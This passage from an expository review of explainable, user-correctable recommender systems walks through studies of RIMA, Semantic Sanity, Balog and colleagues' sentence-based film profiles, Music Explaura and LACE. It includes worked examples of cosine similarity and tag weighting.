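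To investigate this second question, Fostiropoulos and colleagues surveyed 593 users about their interests and compared the answers with the interests proposed by eight models. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 62.3% of its proposed interests matching something the user had reported. The rest could still be correct, because people may forget to mention an interest or not think of it as one. GPT-OSS-120B did nearly as well, at 59.0%, but its precision on the evidence test for the same users was only 31.6%. It evidently proposed many interests that users had reported but for which it had not cited enough behaviour.

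The researchers report a correlation of 0.67 between the eight models' rankings in the survey and their rankings on the researchers' own scores. Models that did well on one measure tended to do well on the other. The correlation doesn't measure how likely a person would be to endorse a particular interest that passed the test.

More behavioural data would not settle whether a user is interested in a topic, because three hundred articles read out of fear look much the same in a log as three hundred read out of interest. Behavioural data also does not capture wishes that people have not yet acted on, such as wanting to get to know opera without ever having listened to it.

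People's choices are imperfect evidence of their tastes because they depend partly on what the system offers. In the TikTok experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, the feed offered far more cooking videos to an account that had been watching them. Anyone who watches some of those adds further evidence of an interest in cooking. A listener who claims to dislike jazz but plays it every evening may be wrong about their own taste, which is a good reason to show them the contradiction but a weak one for resolving it on their behalf. GISTBench's own dataset includes a description of each video and the type of interaction, but not whether the person searched for the video or the platform recommended it. Showing this distinction alongside the other evidence would help people judge an inferred interest.

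Only the listener can endorse an inferred interest. With accretion, the service can add their verdict on "jazz" to the list as explicit evidence with its own date, and keep the five clicks as a true record of what they played. A resolver that puts explicit statements first will then use the verdict. If the listener later plays jazz every evening for two years, the verdict may be out of date, and the service can show them both kinds of evidence and ask again.

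## Keyword and similarity views of a recommended item

People need to check individual recommendations as well as the interests in their profile, because a correct interest can still lead to a poor recommendation and a wrong one can lead to an item they happen to like. Two kinds of explanation help people check how well an item matches their interests. A keyword view shows the words or tags that the item shares with those interests. A similarity view uses numbers, colours or bars to show how close the item is to each interest.

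### Explanations made of shared words

Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney tested keyword explanations for book recommendations in *Explaining Recommendations* (2005). Participants estimated how much they would like a book from the explanation alone, then rated it again after looking at the book's details. A small gap between the two ratings meant the explanation had given them an accurate idea of the book. Keywords did better on this measure than a chart of ratings from readers with similar tastes, which led people to expect too much. The measure suits the match check because an explanation that only makes the book sound appealing raises the first rating and widens the gap.

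In *Tagsplanations* (2009), Jesse Vig, Shilad Sen and John Riedl explained film recommendations with tags written by a community of users. They distinguished tag relevance (how well a tag describes the film) from tag preference (how much the user likes or dislikes the tag). The interface showed both as bars, according to *Justification vs. Transparency* (2023).

Showing a user's preference for a tag separately from the tag's relevance to the item helps the user locate a mistake. Suppose the explanation for a film shows the tag "surreal" with two long bars, one for preference and one for relevance. If the viewer dislikes surreal films, the preference is wrong and the mistake is in their interest model. If the film is a conventional thriller, the relevance is wrong and the mistake is in the film's description. A plain list of shared words shows neither value, so the viewer can't tell from it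 which one is wrong.

Tag clouds show more important words in larger type. Fatih Gedikli, Dietmar Jannach and Mouzhi Ge compared ten types of explanation in *How Should I Explain?* (2014). Tag clouds based on an item's content were particularly good at making the system seem transparent and satisfying users, although they took more effort to read. Guesmi and colleagues cite the study's argument that people will accept this effort to choose well, especially when an item is expensive or risky.

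Matching on exact words can miss relevant items. For example, a search for "oncology" would miss an article about chemotherapy that never uses that word. Many systems therefore compare words by meaning.

### From keywords to a similarity score

A typical system ties an item to a person's interests in four steps:

1. **Extract keywords.** A program scores the words and phrases in the item's text and keeps those that seem most characteristic of it.
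2. **Represent them as vectors.** The system looks up an embedding for each keyword and each interest. These embeddings come from large collections of text, and words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists of numbers.
3. **Compute the similarity.** The usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers.
4. **Display the result.** The system can highlight matching words, mark the item with a coloured band for each related interest, print a score or draw a heatmap.

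For two vectors a and b of length n, the formula is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), it is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Doubling both numbers in a does not change the result, because the formula divides by the length of each vector.

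A system can use cosine similarity to compare two words or to compare an entire profile with an entire item. RIMA, the research application from the University of Duisburg-Essen, does both. According to *Is More Always Better?* (Chatti, Guesmi and colleagues, 2022), it represents all the interests it is using as one vector and a post's keywords as another, and displays the post if their cosine similarity exceeds 40%. Its heatmap compares each interest with each keyword.

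### How one misread interest can produce a high score

Suppose an electrical engineer's profile lists the interests "transformer", "power grid" and "battery storage". Her papers are mostly about transformers, the devices that change voltage, but the system has linked the word to the neural network of the same name, which underlies many language models. It therefore recommends a paper with the keywords "language model", "attention", "translation" and "training data".

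To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each embedding has two numbers instead of hundreds. The first is high for language technology, and the second is high for electrical engineering.

- **Interests:** transformer (1, 0), power grid (0, 1), battery storage (−0.14, 0.99).
- **Keywords:** language model (0.98, 0.20), attention (0.96, 0.28), translation (0.99, 0.14), training data (0.92, 0.39).

The system gives "transformer" a weight of 0.6 because it is common in her papers, and gives the other two interests 0.2 each. The weighted average of the interests is about (0.57, 0.40), and the plain average of the keywords is about (0.96, 0.25). The cosine similarity of these two vectors is 0.94, so the engineer sees a paper with a "94% match".

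The heatmap contains the following values, with darker colours for higher ones:

| Interest | language model | attention | translation | training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| transformer | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| power grid | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| battery storage | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 |

One row is dark and the other two are pale, so the engineer can see that the whole match comes from "transformer". She can also see that the system rates this interest as almost identical to "translation". Voltage transformers have nothing to do with translation, so she can work out that the system used the wrong meaning of the word. With the correct vector, (0, 1), the overall score would have been 0.23, and the paper would have fallen below RIMA's threshold.

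The simpler displays help less here. A coloured band would show that "transformer" caused the match, but she would have no reason to object, since she does study transformers. Highlighting the word in the paper's abstract might even make the match look more convincing.

The overall score is about 0.94, even though eight of the twelve values in the heatmap are below 0.4 and the average of all the values, weighted by interest, is only 0.651. The score is higher than the average because cosine similarity divides the average by the lengths of the two combined vectors, giving 0.651 / (0.697 × 0.995) ≈ 0.94. Interests that point in different directions partly cancel out and produce a shorter vector, which raises the score. A person with varied interests can therefore get a high score for an item that matches only one of them.

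Users cannot tell from the heatmap alone that there is a mistake. A researcher who works on both neural networks and power grids could have the same heatmap, and for them the recommendation would be good.

### RIMA's interest cloud and its explanations of items

RIMA has recommended tweets and scientific papers. It infers a researcher's interests from their publications and, in one version, also from their tweets. *Explaining User Models with Different Levels of Detail for Transparent Recommendation* (Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues, 2022) describes how RIMA extracts keywords from these texts and matches them to Wikipedia articles. This lets it merge synonyms, resolve abbreviations and drop irrelevant words. The engineer's problem could still arise if RIMA matched a keyword to the wrong article.

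The interest cloud shows the resulting interests as a word cloud and explains them at three levels. Hovering over an interest shows what kind of source it came from, such as publications or tweets. Clicking on it opens a window that highlights the interest in the texts where the system found it. A flowchart explains the extraction algorithm with an example.

Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues (2021) add further views of the interest model in *Open, Scrutable and Explainable Interest Models for Transparent Recommendation*. The main cloud covers the top fifteen interests of the past five years, a pie chart shows the top five recent ones, and a stream graph shows how the top ten have changed. People can add and remove interests or change their weights, for instance with sliders or by dragging an interest towards the centre of a radar chart. These changes reorder the recommended tweets. In interviews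 with ten researchers, two said they wanted to see the explanations because their profile contained wrong or unexpected interests, while others were just curious.

RIMA also explains each recommended item at three levels:

- **Basic.** A coloured band links the item to one or more interests, the matching word stands out in the text, and a percentage shows how similar the item is to the interest profile.
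- **Intermediate.** "Why this tweet?" opens the heatmap, with the person's interests on one axis and the tweet's keywords on the other.
- **Advanced.** A diagram uses an example to explain how the algorithm creates embeddings and compares them.

Chatti and colleagues designed these levels around soundness, which is how truthfully an explanation describes the system, and completeness, which is how much of the system it describes. They rate the basic level low on soundness and the heatmap medium, because the heatmap gives actual similarities but not the steps of the calculation. The advanced level is meant to be high on both, but its example is the same for everyone, so the engineer could not learn anything from it about her own "transformer".

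### What 31 researchers thought of the six explanations

Guesmi and colleagues tested these explanations in 2021 with 31 people who had each published at least one scientific paper. Participants explored RIMA's tweet recommendations and then rated all six explanations, three of the interest model (the input) and three of a recommended tweet (the output), on the seven goals from Tintarev and Masthoff's list. The average ratings are out of 5, except for satisfaction, which is out of 7:

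| Goal | Input: basic | Input: intermediate | Input: advanced | Output: basic | Output: intermediate (heatmap) | Output: advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 3.97 | 3.74 | 4.10 | 3.74 | 4.16 | 3.87 |
| Scrutability | 3.29 | 3.03 | 3.06 | 3.45 | 3.39 | 3.10 |
| Trust | 3.52 | 3.43 | 3.67 | 3.44 | 3.72 | 3.66 |
| Effectiveness | 3.42 | 3.42 | 3.48 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.39 |
| Efficiency | 3.52 | 3.32 | 3.10 | 3.94 | 3.84 | 3.13 |
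| Persuasiveness | 3.35 | 3.32 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 3.71 | 3.61 |
| Satisfaction | 5.29 | 4.97 | 5.26 | 5.35 | 5.55 | 4.97 |

The heatmap had the highest average rating for every goal except scrutability and efficiency, but many of the differences were small. The clearest result was that participants rated the basic and intermediate explanations significantly higher for efficiency than the advanced ones. They also found explanations of tweets significantly more effective than explanations of the interest model. Guesmi and colleagues caution that RIMA showed the two on separate pages, which may have disadvantaged the interest explanations.

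The effect of more detail on transparency and trust depended on what RIMA was explaining. For tweets, the intermediate explanation scored highest on both. For the interest model, the advanced explanation scored highest and the intermediate one lowest. Participants' comments suggest that legibility accounts for part of this pattern. The numbers in the advanced diagram for tweets were too small to read, while the flowchart for the interest model was compact and easy to read.

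The questionnaire included the match check under effectiveness, where participants rated whether an explanation "helps me to determine how well the recommendations match my interests". The heatmap had its advantage on this item. For scrutability, participants rated whether the explanation "allows me to give feedback on how well my preferences have been understood", and the study found no significant differences. That is unsurprising, because people changed their interests elsewhere in RIMA and not in the heatmap.

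The scrutability ratings therefore don't show that the heatmap failed to expose mistakes, and several participants wrote that it had helped them identify errors that led to unwanted tweets. Participants had many errors to find, since 14 of the 31 were dissatisfied with the recommendations and the average rating for how well RIMA captured their interests was 2.81 out of 5. They also agreed strongly (4.19) that they had needed to adjust their interests to get suitable recommendations.

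All of this evidence is opinion. The study did not plant a false interest, such as the wrong kind of transformer, to measure how many people noticed it with each explanation. A participant could have felt that the heatmap helped them judge a match and still judged it wrongly.

### Who benefits from more detail?

Two papers from 2022 examine whether people's characteristics affect how they see RIMA's explanations, one for recommended tweets and the other for the interest cloud. Both appear to use the same 31 people as the 2021 study, so they examine those ratings more closely but don't independently confirm them. In the paper on tweets, Chatti and colleagues conclude that explanations should come in several levels of detail, suit particular goals and types of user, and draw on the person's own data.

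For the interest cloud, Guesmi and colleagues found that people who enjoy demanding thinking were more satisfied with the advanced explanation, while others were more satisfied with the basic one. People who were slow to trust others rated the basic explanation highest for scrutability. Participants with more experience of data visualisations rated the advanced explanation lower for scrutability than less experienced participants did, and several complained that it did not use their own data. But one experienced participant said it "shows me why the system might have erred in identifying my interests".

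The paper tested six characteristics against seven goals, which makes 42 combinations. Eight were statistically significant, compared with about two expected by chance. With so few participants, these results are better used to guide further research than to decide who should see which explanation.

*Justification vs. Transparency* describes a redesign of RIMA for scientific papers. In three rounds of design, each with five potential users, participants asked for a way to compare a keyword with each relevant interest, rather than a single similarity score. In the finished version, the height of each coloured band shows how relevant a recommended paper is to an interest. Clicking a keyword opens a bar chart of its three closest interests, and a "Why" button opens a word cloud with bars for all five interests.

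The chart has a limit of three because users did not want to see low similarities. The limit keeps the chart tidy but can remove useful evidence. The engineer learned from the pale rows of her heatmap that nothing else in her profile supported the recommendation. This is harder to see in a chart of the best matches, although people can still check it in the word cloud.

This version also has a "How" button, which opens flowcharts of the algorithm that use the person's own interests. In a study with twelve students and researchers, most said "How" gave them a better sense of transparency and trust. But most found "Why" sufficient for deciding whether a paper was relevant, and expected to use it more often than "How". Four were less satisfied with "How", mainly because it was complex, and one chemical engineer asked what the flowchart had to do with chemical engineers.

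### Pictures or text

The same group later adapted the design for CourseMapper, which recommends videos and Wikipedia articles to learners. They left out the "How" explanation because most users in earlier evaluations had found it too technical or unnecessary. *Interactive Explanation with Varying Level of Details* (Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues, 2023) reports one of these evaluations.

*Visual or Textual* (Ain, Chatti and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of CourseMapper's explanations with 54 participants, who each tried both in random order. One version used coloured bands, bar charts and word clouds, while the other gave the same information in sentences and percentages. The visual version scored higher for trust (5.64 against 5.28 out of 7) and satisfaction (4.21 against 4.01 out of 5). There was no significant difference in transparency or perceived control. Of the 54 participants,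 46 preferred the visual version, often because it was quicker to understand. Personal characteristics made little difference, which Ain and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of both designs.

These results offer little evidence on whether the explanations help users find mistakes. CourseMapper based its recommendations on concepts that learners had marked as not understood, so it had not inferred any interests for them to question. The study did not measure scrutability, and its question about control was about choosing how much detail the explanation gave, not changing the recommendations. The questionnaire measured how willing people were to rely on the system. Ain and colleagues describe the effect as "appropriate trust", meaning that people rely on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong, but people might have trusted a wrong recommendation with attractive graphics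 just as much.

People may not perform best with the explanations they prefer. Ain and colleagues cite an experiment by Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert (2021) in which people preferred visual explanations, but those without expertise did better with textual ones. In CourseMapper, some participants preferred text because they did not have to guess what a colour or chart meant. Most participants (36) considered the detailed explanation unnecessary for deciding whether to watch a video, and Ain and colleagues conclude that explanations in educational recommenders need not be sound or complete as long as people can understand them. This conclusion is reasonable for choosing a video, but not for finding out why the system keeps recommending the wrong ones.

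### Do explanations reveal that the system has misunderstood?

In *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Radensky, Downey and colleagues (2021) asked people this question directly. The study used Semantic Sanity, which recommends computer-science papers and gives each term a weight. Its global explanation lists the 80 terms with the highest weights in the whole feed, and people can search a further list of 15,000. Its local explanation names two to four terms that led it to recommend a particular paper.

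The system chooses the local terms by multiplying each term's weight by its TF-IDF value in the paper, which is high for terms that are frequent in that paper but rare in others. Suppose "misinformation" has a weight of 0.8 and a TF-IDF value of 0.1, while "twitter" has a weight of 0.3 and a TF-IDF value of 0.5. Their products are 0.08 and 0.15, so people need both explanations to see that "twitter" contributes more to this recommendation even though "misinformation" matters more to the feed.

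In an exploratory study, 30 researchers each built a feed on a topic of their own. Half tried the local and global explanations separately, and the other half had both together. They rated whether the explanations helped them "to know when the system doesn't understand my interests". The ratings did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Everyone had some kind of explanation, so the study cannot show whether having one helps people notice misunderstandings.

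People who saw both explanations were more confident that they could say how the feed should change. This difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and a second study of 30 other researchers did not reproduce it.

The second study also included an objective test. Participants saw six papers from a ready-made feed, three of which did not fit the feed's topic. They marked each paper as relevant or irrelevant, stated their confidence, and gained or lost points accordingly. Again, the type of explanation made no significant difference. Radensky and colleagues suggest that researchers are already good at judging papers from titles and abstracts, so explanations helped little. Participants also judged the papers against an assigned topic, which is easier to define than their own interests and which they had less reason to care about.

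Comments from the exploratory study are more encouraging about the global list. One participant noticed that the feed favoured a particular author and then reduced that term's weight. Nine of the 30 participants said they had forgotten the local explanations or rarely used them, while one said this of the global explanation, although the interface's design may have contributed. People may find it easier to spot a mistaken interest in one list than to infer it from explanations of separate papers.

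### Where these views fail

Some words are too ambiguous or too general to show what the system has inferred. "Transformer" looks correct to the engineer until she sees it beside "translation", and "training" could fit almost any profile. Missing words are even harder to notice. In Radensky and colleagues' second study, one ready-made feed was meant to cover educational technologies for demographically diverse users, but the model had focused on ethnic diversity and neglected gender. Nothing on the global list looked wrong, because the term "cultural" was relevant to the topic. In contrast, when the model for a feed on social media misinformation had focused on the coronavirus, the list included an obviously unnecessary term, "covid".

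Designers may also choose keywords for reasons other than accuracy. The most accurate local explanations for different papers in a feed often repeat the same terms, which leaves people with few terms to adjust, so Semantic Sanity added some randomness to its selection of terms. In the exploratory study, people who could already adjust terms in the global list wanted the local explanations to be less varied and to focus on the highest-rated terms.

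A match can be genuine without being the reason the system recommended the item. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Display Content, Display Methods and Evaluation Methods of the HCI*, distinguish between explanations drawn from the recommender's own workings and those a separate method produces afterwards. A service could rank papers by collaborative filtering and then compute a heatmap from their abstracts. The similarities would be correct, but the engineer could remove "transformer" from her profile and still get the paper because her colleagues had read it. For this reason, *Justification vs. Transparency* treats tagsplanations as a justification.

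RIMA is less prone to this problem because the interests and keywords in its heatmap also go into the vectors that determine the overall score. But the heatmap does not show how the system combines them. If all three of the engineer's interests had equal weight, her heatmap would look the same, but the score would fall from 0.94 to 0.62. She could not tell from the colours alone how much an edit would change the score.

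Finally, people may see a bad match and have no way to correct it. RIMA lets people edit their interests, but the engineer wants the system to understand "transformers" differently, not to remove the word from her profile or give it less weight. She might be able to do this by replacing it with "power transformer", if the system interprets that phrase correctly.

A user cannot change the similarity of 0.99 between "transformer" and "translation", because it comes from embeddings that the system uses for everybody. That score is right for a researcher in language technology. A system could let the user reject "translation", but it would then have to turn the rejection into a change to her own interest model.

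## Profiles made of short statements that users can correct

Balog and colleagues built a film recommender that describes a person's tastes in a few short sentences instead of embeddings, which the engineer could not edit. It can rank films by the tags in those sentences, so deleting a sentence removes it from the calculation. A viewer might read in their profile that they like action films, especially violent ones such as *Aliens*, and that they don't like adventure films unless they are also thrillers.

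Each sentence is about a set of films that share a tag, such as "action" or "twist ending". Balog and colleagues cite research in which people could state their tastes more quickly by judging groups of films than by rating single ones. In another study they cite, most people rated a set close to the average of their ratings for its items, though a considerable number tended to rate sets higher or lower. Their own model relies on this average.

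### From ratings to sentences

Suppose a viewer has rated ten films on a scale from −1 (dislike) to 1 (like), with 0 as neutral:

| Films | Tags | Rating of each |
|---|---|---|
| Four | science fiction | −1 |
| Two | science fiction, space | 0.5 |
| Three | Paris, comedy | 1 |
| One | Paris | 1 |

She liked the three comedies because they were funny and the last film because of its lead actor. She doesn't care about Paris, but the system has only her ratings and the films' tags, which don't show her reasons.

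For each tag t, the system takes the mean rating of the n films that have it and subtracts the neutral rating, which is 0:

w(t) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n − 0

Science fiction gets a weight of (−4 + 1) / 6 = −0.5, while Paris and comedy both get 1. A positive weight becomes "You like" and a negative one becomes "You don't like". Because some people rate everything generously, Balog and colleagues also tried using each person's own average as the neutral rating, but this gave worse results.

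A single tag is often too crude. This viewer dislikes most science fiction but quite likes films about space, so the system also computes weights for pairs of tags:

w(a, b) = mean rating of films with both tags − w(a)

For science fiction and space, this is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. The formula subtracts the science fiction weight because a film with both tags also receives that weight, and the two weights should add up to the mean rating of 0.5. Since the second weight reverses the first, the sentence becomes "You don't like science fiction unless it is about space". If the second tag had strengthened the dislike, the sentence would have used "especially if". The model doesn't combine more than two tags because people might naturally ask someone what sort of science fiction they like, but not what sort of science fiction about space exploration they like.

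Someone with many ratings would have far too many tags and pairs to read. The system first drops those that apply to too few of the rated films, and those whose ratings do not differ significantly from neutral. (Ten films are too few for such a test, so the example leaves it out.) It then gives each remaining statement a utility:

U(t) = coverage × significance × |w(t)|

- **Coverage** is the share of the person's rated films that have the tag or the share that lack it, whichever is smaller. A tag that applied to every film would score 0, because it could not tell any of them apart.
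- **Significance** is the size of the weight divided by its standard error, up to a maximum of 2. It marks down weights that rest on few or conflicting ratings.
- **|w(t)|** is the strength of the preference, whether positive or negative.

Paris scores 0.4 × 2 × 1 = 0.8, comedy 0.3 × 2 × 1 = 0.6 and science fiction 0.4 × 1.58 × 0.5 ≈ 0.32. A pair's utility is the utility of its first tag plus the same product for its second tag, calculated using only the films that have the first tag. For science fiction and space, that is 0.32 + 0.33 × 2 × 1 ≈ 0.98.

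Finally, the system selects the k statements to show. It adds them one at a time, always choosing the one that contributes most, and counts only the rated films that no earlier choice has covered. With k = 2, the viewer's profile contains these sentences:

- You don't like science fiction unless it is about space.
- You like films set in Paris.

Even if the profile had room for a third sentence, it would not mention comedy, because the statement about Paris already covers all three comedies. The selection rule prevents repetition, but here it also excludes the true explanation of the viewer's ratings in favor of a false one.

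In the real system, each sentence also names a film the person has rated. Balog and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that an example made a tag's meaning clearer.

### From sentences to a ranking

The system orders films by the estimated odds that the person will like them. This comes down to a sum over the selected tags and pairs:

score = popularity + w(t₁) × log P(t₁) + w(t₂) × log P(t₂) + …

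P(t) is higher for a film that has the tag than for one that doesn't. Its formula is

P(t) = (x + μp) / (μ + 1/p)

where x is 1 if the film has the tag and 0 if not, p is the share of all films that have it, and μ is a constant that keeps P above zero. It follows that having a tag changes a film's score by

w(t) × log(1 + 1/(μp))

compared with an otherwise identical film. Rare tags therefore count for more than common ones.

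Suppose μ is 1, the logarithms are natural, and the tags apply to 1% of films (Paris), 10% (science fiction), 1% (science fiction and space together) and 25% (comedy). A war drama set in Paris then gains 1 × log(101) ≈ 4.62. The viewer sees it at the top of her recommendations, reads her profile and deletes the sentence about Paris. The three comedies are now uncovered, so "You like comedies" takes the free place. These are the scores of three films before and after the edit, relative to a film with none of the tags and leaving out popularity:

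| Film | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| War drama set in Paris | 4.62 | 0 |
| Science fiction film about space | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| Comedy set in Rome | 0 | 1.61 |

One deletion moved the war drama from first place to last. She can also reverse or strengthen a preference by having the system overwrite its weight with −1 or 1.

The optional popularity term is the same for everyone:

popularity = log((likes + 1) / (number of users + 1 − dislikes))

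The popularity term can easily outweigh a statement. Suppose that, of 1,000 users, 400 liked the war drama and 50 disliked it, while 9 liked the space film and 1 disliked it. Their popularity terms are −0.86 and −4.61. After the edit, the war drama still ranks above the space film, with a score of −0.86 against −1.19. The viewer's correction has worked as designed, but she may not notice because the film she objected to has hardly moved in the ranking.

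### What ranking by the visible sentences costs

Balog and colleagues distinguish two versions of the model. The fully transparent version ranks films using only the statements it shows, plus the popularity term if there is one. The partially transparent version shows the same few statements but ranks films using all the candidate statements. In the example, the partial version would have used the weight for comedy from the start. It would also have kept any other candidate statement that the viewer had never seen and so could not correct.

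The researchers compared the two versions in a study with 122 people in the United States, recruited through a crowdsourcing platform. Participants first rated between 20 and 80 films as "dislike", "neutral" or "like", and wrote what they liked or disliked about each. The researchers read these comments to filter out careless participants. Within a day, the participants checked up to five sentences about their tastes and then rated 20 more films, pooled from the recommendations of several methods.

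The results below are NDCG@5 scores, which measure how close the first five items in a list come to the best possible order. Good items count more near the top, and a perfect list scores 1.

| Method | Without popularity | With popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Five visible statements only (full transparency) | 0.543 | 0.748 |
| All candidate statements (partial transparency) | 0.663 | 0.782 |

Full transparency lowered the score by 18% without the popularity term and by 4% with it. Both differences were statistically significant. The largest gap was in mean average precision without the popularity term, where the partial version scored 31% higher than the full one.

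The loss in the second column is small partly because popularity accounts for most of the score. Recommending the most popular films to everyone scored 0.721, only 0.027 less than the five statements combined with popularity. Without the popularity term, the five statements did worse than BPR-SLIM (0.624), a collaborative filtering method that learns how well ratings of some films predict ratings of others. The study also had only 100 films to recommend from, and the researchers had drawn part of their sample from the most frequently rated films, which favours recommending by popularity.

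The model did less well on a standard benchmark with thousands of films. Using all the candidate statements and the popularity term, it reached an NDCG of 0.228, against 0.214 for popularity alone and 0.359 for BPR-SLIM. Balog and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds, because users in the benchmark had never rated about 85% of the films in the model's top ten, and the test counted them all as failures. But the same problem affected the other methods to a similar degree. The paper describes the model as "comparable" to collaborative filtering, which is fair for the user study but generous for the benchmark.

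Recommendations became substantially more accurate as the number of statements in a profile rose from 5 to 15, and improved more slowly between 15 and 30. A designer could therefore recover much of the lost accuracy by showing 15 statements, but users would have three times as many to check as with 5. Since the system selects the most useful statements first, the later ones would also tend to cover fewer films and matter less to each user.

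### How many sentences people accepted

Participants saw a sentence in progressively shorter versions and chose the first that described them accurately. For "You like action films, especially those with sword fights, such as *The Princess Bride*", they could accept the whole sentence, drop the example, drop the sword fights, keep only "You like action films", keep only "You like *The Princess Bride*", or reject everything. Their choice could therefore change a specific part of the model. Dropping the sword fights, for instance, would set the weight for the pairing of action films and sword fights to zero.

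| First version the participant accepted | Two-tag statements (143) | Single-tag statements (417) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole statement with the example | 27% | 37% |
| Whole statement without the example | 7% | 20% |
| First tag with the example | 23% | n/a |
| First tag only | 10% | n/a |
| Example film only | 31% | 36% |
| None | 2% | 7% |

Leaving the examples aside, participants fully accepted 34% of the two-tag statements and 57% of the single-tag ones, which is 285 of 560 statements overall, or about half. The system had ranked these statements as the most useful for describing each person, and most participants had rated the films only the day before.

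The most common error is the one in the Paris example. In about a third of cases, people agreed that they liked or disliked the film but not that they felt the same about its tag. An average rating shows that someone liked several films with a tag, but not that the tag was the reason. Adding a second tag made errors more likely, and a third of the two-tag statements were right about the first tag and wrong about the second. An exception such as "unless it is about space" is more informative when it is true, but it gives people another thing to correct.

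Participants also rejected the example film in 19% of two-tag statements and 27% of single-tag ones, although they had rated the film and it did have the tags. Balog and colleagues doubt that so many people changed their minds within a day, and suspect that many tags didn't fit the films. They had already removed tags that fewer than five users had applied, along with unhelpful ones such as "don't remember". Users can't fix a bad tag by deleting a statement, because the tag is attached to the film and affects everyone's recommendations.

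### Did the corrections improve the recommendations?

To test this, the researchers removed the statements each participant had disagreed with, substituted the next candidates and ranked the films again. NDCG@5 rose from 0.748 to 0.751 with the popularity term and fell from 0.543 to 0.530 without it. No difference between the original and corrected models was statistically significant on any measure.

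Balog and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the results with popularity that "scrutability is in fact being achieved", while advising readers to treat the differences as indicative. This is right in the sense that people could read the statements and identify the ones they disagreed with, and the design guarantees that removing a statement changes the scores. But the study does not show that people who correct their profiles get better recommendations. The increase of 0.003 with popularity could easily be chance, and the fall of 0.013 without popularity is no better as evidence that corrections do harm.

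The researchers attribute the weak result to using only half of the feedback. When a participant confirmed that they liked action films, the system left the weight unchanged, although it could have raised it. Two other explanations are plausible. Nobody checked the replacement statements, and if these were as unreliable as the originals, about half of them were wrong too. A false statement can also be a useful predictor. The viewer in the example doesn't care about Paris, but if many Paris films are light comedies, the false statement helped the system recommend some films she would enjoy, and deleting it would lose those recommendations.

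NDCG may also be the wrong measure, because it shows whether the whole list suits the person, while someone who deletes a sentence wants a particular change, such as fewer films set in Paris. Radlinski and colleagues later proposed checking whether certain unwanted items disappear, which would test for such a change directly. Participants in the 2019 study never saw a list respond to their edits, because the researchers had prepared the films in advance to cover the possible answers and compared the rankings afterwards.

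### Steering with a tag cloud

Ten years earlier, a team at Sun Labs let people steer recommendations by changing the size of words. *Generating transparent, steerable recommendations from textual descriptions of items* (Green, Lamere and colleagues, 2009) describes each item by a "textual aura" of words collected from written descriptions. Balog and colleagues call this a preliminary attempt at explanations that are both transparent and scrutable.

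Paul Lamere, one of the developers, introduced the resulting tool for discovering musicians, the Music Explaura, in Music Machinery's *Music discovery is a conversation not a dictatorship* (2009). A listener who likes Jimi Hendrix but wants something bluesier can shrink the word "psychedelic" in the tag cloud and enlarge "blues". The list of similar artists immediately shifts toward artists more like Cream than The Doors.

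Lamere, Green and colleagues (2015) explain the mechanism in their patent, *Method and apparatus for user-steerable recommendations*. The system weights each artist's tags by TF-IDF, so a rare tag like "shoegaze" counts for more than a common one like "rock". It then ranks artists by the cosine similarity between their tag clouds and the tag cloud on the screen.

With made-up weights for two tags, psychedelic and blues, Hendrix might have (3, 2), The Doors (3, 1) and Cream (1, 3). The Doors are closer to Hendrix, with a similarity of 0.96 compared with 0.79 for Cream. If the listener shrinks "psychedelic" from 3 to 1, the cloud becomes (1, 2). The similarity falls to 0.71 for The Doors and rises to 0.99 for Cream.

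People can also add or remove tags, give a tag a negative weight to avoid it, or require every recommended artist to have a certain tag. They can also build a cloud from scratch. When they ask why the system recommended an artist, it shows the tags the two clouds share, with larger type for stronger overlaps. These tags produced the similarity score, so the explanation describes the actual calculation.

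This gives people finer control than accepting or rejecting a sentence, since they can ask for slightly less of something. But the cloud they edit describes Jimi Hendrix, not the listener, so editing it is like adjusting a search query and does not correct a system's mistakes about the listener's tastes. A recommender could also store a listener's tastes as a cloud, but it would have to infer them from evidence and could get them wrong.

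It is unclear how well the steering works. Green and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary, and the patent contains no results from users. Lamere found the tool "quite addicting", but he disclosed that he had worked on it for several years.

### Concepts tied to a person's own documents

LACE, a more recent system for recommending texts, keeps the short profile but does not rank texts by the profile's words alone. Mysore, Jasim and colleagues (2023) object in *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* that the fully transparent version of the 2019 model needs items that already have tags and ignores the rest of their content.

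LACE starts with documents the person has saved or written and works in three steps:

1. It computes an embedding for each sentence in these documents and selects the concepts closest to them from a large inventory. The concepts, such as "sentiment analysis", form the profile.
2. It assigns each sentence mainly to the few concepts that fit it best. The weighted average of the embeddings assigned to a concept becomes the person's own value for it.
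3. It ranks new documents by how close their sentences are to these values, using only the part of the profile that fits each document best.

The same word can therefore have different values for different people. For the electrical engineer, the value of "transformer" would be an average of sentences from her own papers, which are about changing voltages. This could prevent the confusion with language models, as long as the system assigned the right sentences to the word.

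The personal values also improve accuracy considerably. In one test on scientific papers, LACE reached an NDCG@20 of 27.47 out of 100 without training on users' behaviour. When Mysore and colleagues ranked papers by the embeddings of the concepts alone, the score fell to 3.90. They compare this reduced model to the tag-based approach of Balog and colleagues, although the reduced model lacks the ratings and pairs of tags used in that approach. The result suggests that a list of concept names leaves out most of the information the system needs, but people cannot read the averages that supply the rest. Mysore and colleagues accept this and aim to make the profile readable, but not the model.

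People can select concepts in a LACE profile, either to receive only papers that match them or to exclude them. They can also add, delete and rename concepts. Renaming a concept makes the system reassign the sentences, so the edit changes the hidden values as well as the label. Adding an interest that doesn't appear in the person's documents is harder, since there are no suitable sentences to average. Mysore and colleagues regard this as closer to a search problem.

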